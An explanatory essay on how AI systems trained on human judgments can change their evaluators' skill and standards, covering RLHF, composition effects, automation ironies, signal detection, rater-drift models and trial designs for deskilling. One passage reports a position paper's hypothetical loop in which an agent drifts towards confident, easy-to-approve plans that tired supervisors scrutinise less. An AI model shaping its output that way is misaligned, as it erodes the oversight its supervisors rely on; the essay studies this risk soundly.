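# How learning systems change the competence of the people who supervise them

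## How a learner can change the people who supervise it

Many AI systems learn from people's judgments. Contractors pick the better of two chatbot answers, radiologists correct a program's reading of a scan, and programmers approve or refuse the steps that a coding agent proposes. In each case the program is the learner, and the person who answers its queries, rates its output or checks its work is its evaluator, or supervisor. Evaluators change over time, although engineers often treat them as a fixed, slightly noisy source of information. They improve at what they practise and lose skills they stop using, and their idea of a good answer shifts with the answers they have recently seen. Since the learner determines much of what they see, it can change the judgment its training depends on.

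### The supervision cycle

Supervision of this kind runs in a cycle. The learner gives the evaluator an output or a query (a case that needs an answer), the evaluator judges it, and a training procedure adjusts the learner to fit the judgment. The adjusted learner then produces the next output or query, so what the evaluator sees depends partly on their earlier judgments.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the cycle its modern form. They trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them the score. As a program acted, a contractor compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. A second network, the reward predictor, learned to predict these choices, and the program learned to behave in ways the predictor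 rated highly. The program's training, the contractor's comparisons and the predictor's training ran at the same time, each supplying the next. People judged less than 1% of what the programs did, and most tasks needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of their time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same cycle to language models. In the standard version, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers first train a model on example answers written by people, then ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Comparing answers is easier than writing an ideal one and avoids the inconsistency of numerical scores, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. A reward model learns to predict the choices, usually on the assumption that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 /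 (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Under this formula, people choose A half the time when d = 0 and about 88% of the time when d = 2. Finally, the developers adjust the language model towards answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Newer methods skip the separate reward model, or replace some of the human judgments with those of another AI or with automatic checks.

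Developers repeat this cycle many times. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic retrained their models roughly every week and returned the new versions to crowdworkers, who talked with them and chose between two replies at each turn. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also collected new preference ratings in every cycle.

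All of this requires some assumption about the evaluator's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, regardless of the pair. Many of the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues give each annotator a reliability parameter, β, which multiplies d, so annotators with a higher β make choices that follow the reward more closely. Some recent versions let β vary with the kind of prompt. But keeping β constant over time assumes that a contractor who has judged three thousand pairs will judge the next one the same way they judged the first, and nothing in the cycle guarantees this.

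### Queries, confidence displays and curricula

A learner can affect its evaluator through the questions it asks. Suppose someone is teaching a robot arm to assemble a chair, the running example in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023). The robot shows two possible movements and the teacher picks one. If both movements reach correctly for the chair leg but then carry it to different places, the teacher can infer that the robot has learned to grasp the leg but not where to put it. Although the query is meant to get information from the teacher, it has also given the teacher information about the robot, which will probably make the next demonstration better.

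A confidence display is any signal of how sure the AI is, whether a number, a word or a tone. It can lead people to skip checks they know how to make. For example, when a plant-identification app labels a photograph "wild garlic, 97%", a forager who would otherwise have crushed a leaf and smelled it might put the plant straight in the basket. The number may well be accurate on average, but wild garlic has poisonous lookalikes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a similar effect among people checking facts. When the AI showed explanations, labels and confidence scores, people over-relied on it, following it where it was wrong and they would have done better alone. Showing search results and evidence without a verdict encouraged more appropriate trust.

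The remaining channel is the curriculum, meaning the selection and order of cases a person sees, whether or not anyone designed it to teach. For example, an email filter removes crude frauds and lets convincing ones through, so its owner practices only on the convincing ones. That might make the owner better at spotting fraud, or it might teach nothing, since most people never find out which of the messages they trusted were fraudulent.

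These channels overlap, because a rule for choosing queries also determines what the evaluator practices on. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics for RLHF, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), other things being equal, where p is the predicted probability that the person will prefer answer A. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%, so a comparison that could go either way gives the learner roughly five times as much information as one with a nearly certain result. A learner that selects queries efficiently will therefore send its evaluator many close calls. The formula doesn't measure whether close calls are good for the evaluator.

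### The co-adaptive loop

A learner and its evaluator form a co-adaptive loop when each repeatedly changes in response to the other. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) uses the term for a cycle in which a person's mental picture of the AI changes as they teach it, while the AI's model of the person's goals changes as it learns. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) includes the example of brain-computer interfaces, where the user learns to produce signals that the software can decode while the software adjusts to that user's signals.

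Such a loop need not be harmful. Habibian and colleagues report that robots that communicate what they have learned can get better teaching in return. But a fault on either side can also pass to the other and back again. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish a fast loop, in which the system assesses the situation and responds within a task, from a slow one, in which the system and the person both change over repeated encounters. Changes in competence happen mostly in the slow loop, which is also harder to observe.

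### Skill, standard and difficulty

If an evaluator's ratings look worse in June than they did in January, the evaluator may have become less able to tell good work from bad, which is a change in skill. Researchers express the part of this change due to AI help as a skilling effect, which compares a person's unaided accuracy with what it would have been without the help. Or the evaluator may still see everything they saw in January but have moved the line between acceptable and unacceptable work. This is a change of standard, called evaluator drift when it happens over time. The evaluator may also be unchanged, and the cases may have become harder.

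MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people scored the same step by a virtual dog higher if they had first watched a dog perform badly. Online workers had to train the dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. For the first two rounds, some watched a bad dog, which walked straight through the green squares; others watched an "alright" dog, which avoided them but took a detour, or a good dog, which took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The workers scored each step from −50, a mild electric shock, to 50, praise and treats. The first step of the third round received an average score of 9.8 from workers who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good dog. Only the bad-dog group differed reliably from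 the others.

MacGlashan and colleagues regard such scoring as sensible teaching, in which a trainer rewards an improvement and then discourages the same behaviour once the learner can do better. These workers are therefore not incompetent. Problems arise when a training procedure treats the score as a fixed measure of the step's worth, because a change in the learner's past behaviour then looks like a change in what people want.

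People also judge inconsistently, which makes real changes in their judgment harder to detect. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Skill and standards are unlikely to change much in three days, so much of the disagreement is presumably noise, and a researcher who wants to show a real change has to find one larger than this disagreement.

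### The composition effect

When cases get harder, the effect can look almost exactly like a loss of skill in the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of plain errors and 40% of subtle ones. At first, 80 of every 100 errors in the learner's output are plain. Training then removes most of the plain errors, so only 20 of the next 100 errors are plain. The evaluator's overall catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, even though they are as good as before at catching each kind of error.

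| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain errors | 80 | 20 |
| Plain errors caught (90%) | 72 | 18 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 80 |
| Subtle errors caught (40%) | 8 | 32 |
| All errors caught, out of 100 | 80 | 50 |

The share of errors caught falls from 80% to 50%, although the evaluator is exactly as good as before. This is the composition effect, a change in measured accuracy caused by a different mix of cases. Its size is the gap between the two catch rates multiplied by the shift in the mix, here 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percentage points. The effect can easily outweigh a real change in skill. If the evaluator had meanwhile learned to catch 55% of subtle errors, the total would still have fallen, to 62%. If the mix instead shifts from mostly subtle errors to mostly plain ones, an evaluator who has become ten points worse at catching both kinds will still appear to improve, from 50% to 70%.

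David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described this problem for medical diagnostic tests in 1978. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that errors concentrate near the borderline between sick and healthy, so a test's measured performance depends on how many borderline patients are in the sample. In the paper's hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection detects 97% of infections in a study that compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% in the general population.

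Jain and colleagues had people rate the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences without assistance. The raters' majority verdict was right on 80.6% of all the sentences, but on only 71.3% of the 280 where an AI rater had low confidence. Both figures come from the same people and the same ratings, but the second covers a smaller, harder set. Sending people only the cases that the AI is unsure about is reasonable, since the AI rater was right on only 60.5% of those 280, but a manager who tracked the raters' average accuracy would see it drop by nine points on the first day.

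The explanations are harder to separate outside an experiment. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the models supplying the answers improved, annotators marked a sharply rising share of pairs as nearly equal or too close to call. Meta attributes this to the difficulty of choosing between two equally good answers. That is plausible, and would mean that the cases had changed. But over the same weeks, Meta took on more annotators, the existing ones grew familiar with the work, and the conversations became longer. If annotators had rated some of the first week's pairs again in the last week, Meta could have checked whether their standard had changed too.

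### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry that a machine might make its supervisor less competent is older than machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both jobs require skills that the operator used to maintain by running the process by hand.

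She argues that an expert who has spent a long time monitoring a process may perform like a beginner when taking over, because manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong, and then they need more skill than usual. People also check a system less carefully after it has run acceptably for a long time, a tendency that later researchers named automation complacency.

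Bainbridge also reported a concern that later operators would never acquire the manual skills of their predecessors. The first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of their monitors, who had been manual operators. She recommended giving operators a period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need manual intervention, may require the most operator training.

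The paper draws on existing studies and practical experience rather than a new experiment, and its best evidence concerns the physical control of machinery. How far that evidence applies to judging a paragraph or a diagnosis is an open empirical question. Bainbridge's point that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by removing the easy parts closely fits the arithmetic above. An AI that removes obvious errors immediately lowers its evaluator's measured accuracy through the composition effect, and may lower it further over time if the evaluator loses skill from lack of practice.

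Her control systems did not learn from their operators, however. A sleepy operator could miss a fault, but the controller would not adapt to the sleepiness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how a learning agent can adapt to a tired supervisor. The supervisor approves the agent's plans quickly, perhaps because they read fluently. If developers count these approvals as successes and train on them, the agent shifts towards confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which supervisors then scrutinise less. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a result for the user to assess, whereas an agent needs authorisation for actions in a plan already under way.

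That reply explains why adapting may be harder, but not whether people manage it anyway. Mitchell and colleagues describe their loop as a potential one in a position paper, and did not test it on real supervisors. Few researchers have run a comparable test. Of the 50 works on adaptive collaboration that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 23 were single-shot designs in which neither side adapts, 11 followed people beyond a single episode, and 7 studied adaptation on both sides. To detect deskilling, researchers must measure the same people again in a later session.

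## How a change in competence is measured

Testing the same people before and after they use AI is not enough to show deskilling, because their skill can also change for other reasons. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants worked alone, then with an AI they could ask for help, then alone again. Those who never asked for help improved substantially between the first and last phases, presumably through practice. Someone who did ask could therefore have improved and still ended up less skilled than they would have been without the AI.

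In the last phase, the people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. That gap is not a clean estimate of the skilling effect, because the researchers randomised what a request cost but participants decided whether to make one. Those who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often.

### Four effects of help

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that separate these possibilities. Their setting is a person who makes many similar decisions, such as a doctor diagnosing patients, while a program sometimes displays a recommendation. Write Y(h, z) for average accuracy at a given moment. The history h is 1 if people have had help on every earlier case and 0 if they have never had it, and z is 1 if they have help on the present case and 0 if they do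 not. Here are some invented figures:

| | Help on this case | No help on this case |
|---|---|---|
| Never helped before | Y(0, 1) = 82% | Y(0, 0) = 75% |
| Always helped before | Y(1, 1) = 80% | Y(1, 0) = 70% |

Each effect is a difference between two of these cells.

| Effect | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 80 − 75 = +5 points |
| Immediate | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 82 − 75 = +7 points |
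| Habituation | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | 80 − 82 = −2 points |
| Skilling | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 70 − 75 = −5 points |

The global effect is the difference between everyone always having the program and nobody having it, and it always equals the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that reports only the +5 would miss that the program adds seven points for a newcomer and that regular use takes two of them away. The same +5 could also come from an immediate effect of −3 and a habituation effect of +8, if the program confused people until they learned to use it. In that case, Wang and Baiocchi suggest training people before they use it on real patients, or redesigning the display. Where the benefit fades, they suggest refresher training, or showing recommendations only on the cases where people are likely to find them useful. A manager can't learn from these numbers why the benefit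 faded. People may have started following the program blindly or ignoring it, and they recommend interviews to find out which.

The skilling effect is not part of that sum, and it is easy to miss when a program succeeds. In the example, everyone who uses the program is more accurate than they would be if they had never used it, but their unaided accuracy has fallen by five points. If a hospital switched the program off for a day, accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%. Half of that drop would be skill that the staff had lost while using the program, so the hospital might overestimate the program's value by crediting it with all ten points.

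The definitions also help to explain why a benefit shrinks over time. Suppose the program was worth nine points on the first day, before anyone had got used to it, and is worth five now. Two of the four lost points are due to habituation. The other two are due to a fall in the immediate effect, from nine points to seven, for people who have never used the program. Those people may have become better at the job on their own, or the patients may have changed.

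### Staggered starts and stops

The same person can't have always had help and never had it, so a researcher has to estimate the four cells from different people, assigned at random. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. One group has help throughout and another never has it. Other groups start without help and gain it at staggered times, and the rest start with help and lose it at staggered times. Hospitals already run stepped wedge trials with staggered starts. Wang and Baiocchi add the staggered stops, which make the skilling effect measurable.

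In the third round of such a trial, comparing people who have just lost help with people who have never had it gives the skilling effect. Comparing people who have just gained help with the same never-helped group gives the immediate effect, and comparing them with people who have had help all along gives the habituation effect. Someone due to start receiving help in round five counts as never helped until then. After the round in which they switch, people no longer fit any of the four cells, so the trial loses useful participants with every round.

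Most researchers use simpler designs. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help published between January 2023 and June 2026. All of them included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 took any steps to measure how the effect changed with repeated use or whether it lasted after the help ended. The count is approximate because an AI tool screened the trials and read them first, and Wang then corrected its answer on this point for 36 of them.

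In 52 of the trials, the researchers randomised case by case, so the same doctor could have help with one patient and not with the next. This design gives biased results if earlier help affects later decisions. A doctor who has help on half of their cases never gets fully used to it, and their unaided cases no longer show how a doctor with no exposure would decide.

In one of the paper's models, people agree with the algorithm more often the more they have used it, whether or not it is right. In a long trial, the estimated global effect then differs from the true one by −(1 − p)(2a − 1)b, where p is the share of cases with help, a is the algorithm's accuracy and b is the rise in the agreement rate from no earlier exposure to constant exposure. With p = 0.5, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by six percentage points. If people instead grow tired of false alerts and begin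 to ignore the algorithm, a case-by-case trial overstates the benefit.

The double wedge removes this bias but adds random error. In the paper's simulations of growing agreement, it gave the more accurate estimate of the global effect only with more than about 175 decision-makers when b was 0.2, and more than about 3,700 when b was 0.05. The median trial in the paper's review had 89. Researchers who want to estimate only the global effect in a small trial may therefore do better with a simpler design, but randomising case by case cannot isolate the skilling effect without further assumptions about how people behave.

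### When the algorithm learns too

Wang and Baiocchi assume that nobody retrains the algorithm during the trial and that help given to one person does not affect another person's decisions. Both assumptions fail for a learner that trains on its evaluators' judgments.

If a scan-reading program retrains every night on radiologists' corrections, then after six months it has been shaped by its regular users but not by a newcomer. Comparing regular users with newcomers is meant to measure what regular use does to radiologists (the habituation effect), but the difference now also includes how well the program suits its regular users. And because everyone shares the program, one radiologist's careless corrections change the advice all the others receive, including those in a different arm of the trial.

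The skilling effect remains more usable than the other three when the program changes, because it compares people who are all working alone. It still measures how a period of help changed their unaided accuracy, although "help" now covers every version of the program they used. To measure the other three effects, a researcher could give each group of evaluators its own copy of the program and randomise whole groups, as Wang and Baiocchi suggest for staff who influence one another. This takes many more participants, since a group of twenty radiologists then counts as little more than one. Wang and Baiocchi leave to future work the case in which person and algorithm adapt to each other.

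### Separating skill from standard

A trial also needs a score to compare. The percentage of flaws that an evaluator catches is a poor one, because anyone can raise it by flagging more. Signal detection theory addresses this by counting both missed flaws and false alarms. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model the checking of AI work.

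The theory assumes that every item leaves the evaluator with some degree of suspicion. Flawed items arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the two bell curves overlap, and the evaluator flags whatever exceeds a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the share of flawed items that the evaluator flags and F the share of sound items flagged by mistake, then

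d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the curve below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84.

Suppose an evaluator flags 80% of flaws in January and 60% in June. What happened depends on the false alarms.

| | Flaws flagged | Sound work flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
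| June, if the standard changed | 60% | 7% | 1.73 | 0.61 |
| June, if skill declined | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

If false alarms fell to 7%, the evaluator can tell good work from bad about as well as before, but now applies a stricter standard for calling something a flaw and so lets more flaws through. If false alarms stayed at 20%, the evaluator has become worse at telling good work from bad. The evaluator misses 40% of the flaws in both cases, but clearer instructions might be enough to fix a changed standard, whereas a loss of skill calls for training or practice.

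Overall accuracy would not help here. The change of standard lowers the share of correct verdicts from 80% to 76.5% when half the items contain flaws, but raises it to almost 90% when only one in ten does.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) used this method to evaluate a training course. The course showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so it might have just taught them to answer "AI" more often. After the course, d′ had risen by 0.36, while the criterion had shifted towards answering "AI" by a small amount that could be due to chance. Most of the improvement was therefore in telling real images from AI-generated ones.

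A person's d′ can fall without any change in their ability, because it also depends on how easy the cases are to tell apart. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, and how well they spotted an algorithm's false matches depended on which algorithm had produced them and on its security setting. An algorithm that makes fewer but more convincing mistakes would lower its reviewers' d′ without changing their ability, which is another example of the composition effect. Signal detection separates a person's ability from the standard they apply, but a researcher has to control the cases to rule out a change in difficulty.

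### Known-answer items

The usual way to control the cases is to mix cases with known answers into the ordinary work without marking them, as airports do with test images in baggage screening. For signal detection, these cases must include sound work as well as flawed work. Otherwise, an evaluator who flags everything gets a perfect score.

Test items must be equally hard at each measurement, but people may remember them if they see the same ones twice. The study of intelligence analysts therefore used two sets of images. Some analysts saw set A before the training and set B after it, and others did the reverse, so any difference in difficulty between the sets cancelled out in the average. The method works less well for tracking one evaluator, who can take the sets in only one order.

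Peh and colleagues point out that a test item no longer measures the same thing once it circulates among candidates, so computerised tests limit how often any one item appears. Items can also become outdated when the learner keeps improving, because flawed answers from last year's model may look so unlike this year's that evaluators recognise them as planted test items. Replacing them with current flaws keeps the test realistic, but then a lower score could mean only that the new flaws are subtler.

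When evaluators answer test items with AI help, their scores partly measure the AI. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a test of AI use for employers, define an item's "AI floor" as the success rate of someone who just submits the AI's answer. If the floor is f and the person's chance of success is P, the item gives only 1 − f/P as much information about the person as it otherwise would. For example, if copying the AI succeeds 60% of the time and the person succeeds 80% of the time, each item gives a quarter of the information, so the test needs four times as many items for the same precision. Items that the AI gets wrong are the most informative about an aided evaluator.

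Even when evaluators work without help, measurements of their individual skill are imprecise. An evaluator who judges 100 flawed and 100 sound items, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, has a d′ of 1.68 with a standard error of about 0.2. The d′ from two such sessions would have to differ by almost 0.6 before a researcher could be reasonably confident that the evaluator had changed. The analysts' improvement of 0.36 would be too small to detect in any one of them. Known-answer items can show fairly easily how a group's skill changes, but identifying the individuals who are losing skill takes hundreds of items per person.

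### Models of rater severity

Examination boards have a related problem, since a student's essay can get a lower mark from a harsh examiner, or from the same examiner on a harsh day. Their standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989. For any two neighbouring marks, it sets

log(probability of the higher mark / probability of the lower) = ability − difficulty − severity − threshold,

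where the threshold reflects how hard that particular step up the scale is. If the other terms add up to 1 and the examiner's severity is 0, the student gets the higher of the two marks 73% of the time. With a severity of 1, the figure is 50%. When several examiners mark the same essays, a computer can estimate all these quantities together and correct the marks for severity.

The basic model gives each rater one severity throughout. The model in Uto (2022), *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, lets severity change from day to day, assuming that each day's severity is probably close to the previous day's. It also estimates how much each rater's severity typically changes. In the study, ten raters each marked 134 student essays in random order over four days. Most were fairly steady, but one became more lenient by 0.46 over the first three days,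 on a scale where the students' abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. Another became more lenient on the second day but ended harsher than at the start.

To check the model, Uto asked three more raters to drift on purpose: one to become harsher each day, one to become more lenient and one to alternate. The model recovered all three patterns. This is a good test of whether it can detect a large drift, though deliberate drift is probably cruder than the gradual kind that a conscientious rater doesn't notice.

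Severity corresponds roughly to the criterion in signal detection. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) add a counterpart to d′, a discrimination parameter that can rise with practice or fall with fatigue. They also allow the previous item to influence the current rating. They fitted the model to data from 100 people who each rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible ten odours were. Average discrimination rose by about 28% between the first odour and the eighth or ninth, then fell slightly.

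The evidence for the influence of the previous odour was weaker, and the estimates for individual raters were compatible with no effect. Allowing for order improved the model's fit only slightly, and most of its advantage over older models came from letting raters differ in how they treated particular odours. Still, if people discriminate better by their ninth odour than their first, a study that compares an evaluator's first judgments with later ones will find a gain in skill that AI did not cause.

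These rater models detect drift by comparing raters who judge the same material in different states. Uto's raters marked the essays in different orders, so an essay that one person read on Monday reached another on Thursday. AI supervision often lacks this overlap, because developers usually collect ratings of each model version only while it is current. If all the evaluators become more lenient together, perhaps because they have been reading the same fluent answers, the ratings rise and the AI model appears to have improved. As with Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2, developers could distinguish leniency from improvement only by having some old outputs rated again. Even then, a rater model measures only how consistent the raters are. There is no correct answer to how edible an odour is, and raters who agree on a mistake are still classed as good raters.

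### When the reference answer is wrong

Known-answer items are scored against answers written by people, who make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, checking their answers against solutions by the experts who had contributed the problems. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several wrong. When the team went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case, which brought its final score to 49 out of 50.

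The problem is more widespread in older tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), reviewers examined 98 physics questions that an audit had rejected from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions. They blamed the benchmark in 86 cases, the grader in 4 and the model in 8. They also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in a benchmark on condensed matter theory. A researcher who used those questions to test physicists supervising an AI would have marked many correct judgments as mistakes.

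Random errors in the reference answers mostly make differences between evaluators harder to detect. If 10% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no items are wrong, an evaluator with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 74%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 12, but the order stays the same.

Errors in the answer key are worse when evaluators make the same mistakes, because they can reverse the result. Suppose 10 of 100 items have wrong answers in the key, all due to a mistake that physicists commonly make. In January, an evaluator makes the same mistake on those 10 items and judges 80 of the other 90 correctly, so the score is 90% but true accuracy is 80%. By June, after months of working with a strong AI, the evaluator has learned to avoid the mistake and is otherwise unchanged. True accuracy has risen to 90% but the score has dropped to 80%, so a skilling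 effect of 10 points would look like deskilling.

Rechecking the reference wherever a strong model disagrees with it, as Chandra and colleagues did, corrects only some of the errors, because when the model and the reference share a mistake, they agree and nobody looks. Reviewers can reduce this problem by also rechecking a random sample of the agreements. They also need to settle disputed items without deferring to the learner, or it will help write the test that measures its supervisors. In physics an expert can redo the calculation, but for a summary or a piece of advice there may be nothing to recalculate. It is then safer to plant a specific error in work that several people have checked independently, since at least that error is certain to be there.

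## A formal model of an algorithm that teaches while it assists

A mathematical model can show what kind of help an algorithm should give if its designer cares about later results as well as present ones. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that chooses which information a person sees. The person makes the decision and learns only about the information they have seen. The algorithm does not learn, so the model covers only the half of the co-adaptive loop in which a curriculum affects the person who follows it.

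### Hidden tests and misread tests

The main example is a doctor who estimates a patient's risk of bacterial infection from test results. The true risk is a weighted sum,

y = c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ,

where xᵢ is the result of test i (rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1), aᵢ is the weight that the result deserves, and c is the average risk. The doctor has their own weights, hᵢ, which may be wrong. For each patient, the algorithm picks at most k tests. The doctor adds up the results using the weights h, and treats every test they did not see as average.

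Noti and colleagues assume that the test results are independent of one another. If the doctor also has the average risk right, the expected squared error is

(sum of aᵢ² over the hidden tests) + (sum of (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over the tests shown).

Hiding a test adds more error to the doctor's prediction when the test is more informative, and showing it adds more error when the doctor's weight is further from the true one. Seeing the result therefore improves the prediction only if the doctor's weight lies between zero and twice the true weight. A doctor who gives a test more than twice its true weight predicts better without it.

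Each time the doctor sees a test, their weight for it moves closer to the true one, while their weights for hidden tests stay the same. The algorithm minimises the total squared error over the present and future patients, with each patient's squared error multiplied by δᵗ, where t is the number of patients who came before. The patience parameter, δ, lies between 0 and 1. Later patients count for almost nothing when δ is near 0, and almost as much as the present one when it is near 1. δ can also be read as the chance, after each patient, that the doctor and the algorithm will see another one together.

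### Three tests

Suppose there are three tests and the algorithm may show all of them. The doctor reads test 2 correctly, slightly overrates test 3 and badly overrates test 1, which is the most informative.

| | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if hidden | Error if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Test 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Test 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

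For a single patient, the best choice is to show tests 2 and 3, with an error of 0.09 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.0925. Showing all three gives an error of 0.2525, which is worse than showing none (0.14).

Now suppose that the doctor sees many patients and learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm keeps showing tests 2 and 3, the doctor corrects the small mistake about test 3 and the error settles at 0.09. It never falls further, because the doctor never sees test 1. If the algorithm shows all three, the first patient costs 0.2525 and every later prediction is perfect. These are the running totals when every patient counts equally:

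| Patients so far | Tests 2 and 3 | All three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0925 | 0.2525 |
| 2 | 0.1825 | 0.2525 |
| 3 | 0.2725 | 0.2525 |
| 10 | 0.9025 | 0.2525 |

Showing test 1 to teach the doctor increases the loss by 0.16 on the first patient and reduces it by 0.09 on each later one, so teaching gives a lower total loss if there are at least three patients. If each successive patient's loss is discounted by a factor δ, the later reductions add up to 0.09 × δ/(1 − δ), which equals 0.16 when δ = 0.64. Below that value, showing only tests 2 and 3 is better. If δ is instead read as the chance of continuing to another patient, 0.64 means that the doctor and the algorithm will see 2.8 patients together on average.

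The break-even patience is higher when the doctor learns more slowly. It is 0.70 if each use of a test halves the doctor's mistake about its weight, and 0.90, or about ten patients on average, if each use removes only a tenth of the mistake.

### Why the best selection never changes

Noti and colleagues prove that, in their model, some policy that shows the doctor the same set of tests every time is at least as good as any other, so starting with easy tests and introducing harder ones later has no advantage over the best fixed set. Suppose the algorithm does better by showing set B today than set A. By tomorrow the doctor will have had more practice with B and no more with A, so B's advantage cannot shrink. If the algorithm is ever going to teach test 1, it should therefore start with the first patient. In the example with δ = 0.8, the discounted total is 0.2525 for teaching at once, 0.2925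 for waiting one patient and 0.4525 for never teaching.

This makes the best set easy to find. Each test has a lifetime value,

aᵢ²/(1 − δ) − (aᵢ − hᵢ)² × (1 + δφ(1) + δ²φ(2) + …),

where hᵢ is the doctor's starting weight and φ(m) is the share of the original squared mistake that remains after m uses. The algorithm ranks the tests by this value and shows the top k, leaving out any with a negative value. As δ rises, the chosen set becomes more informative, and above some level of patience it is the most informative set that the limit allows. Faster learning also favours more informative tests, or at least never less informative ones.

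Even a very patient algorithm teaches the doctor only about the tests it will show. In a second example, the algorithm can show one of two tests, with true weights of 1 and 0.4. The doctor's weights are −0.5 and 0.75, so the doctor reads the better test backwards. If the doctor learns in one step, the algorithm should choose the better test whenever δ is above about 0.6. But then the doctor never sees the other test and continues to give it almost twice its proper weight. The objective includes only accuracy with the algorithm's help, so correcting that mistake has no value. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes later unaided skill an explicit goal of the assistance, and tests the idea on people learning to drive in a simulator.

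### An algorithm judged on immediate results

Many developers score an assistant on how good each decision is at the time, which amounts to setting δ to 0. In the three-test example, such an assistant hides test 1 permanently. Hiding it will keep scoring better, because the doctor never learns to read the test and showing it would always make the next prediction worse. Hiding it would also score better in a trial that gave some doctors all three tests for only one or two patients. The trial would need at least three patients per doctor to reverse that result.

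If this doctor later has to work without the algorithm and runs all three tests, the squared error will be 0.25, whereas a doctor who had always run all three would by then make no errors. The skilling effect is negative because the algorithm kept the first doctor from learning something they would have learned alone, not because they forgot anything.

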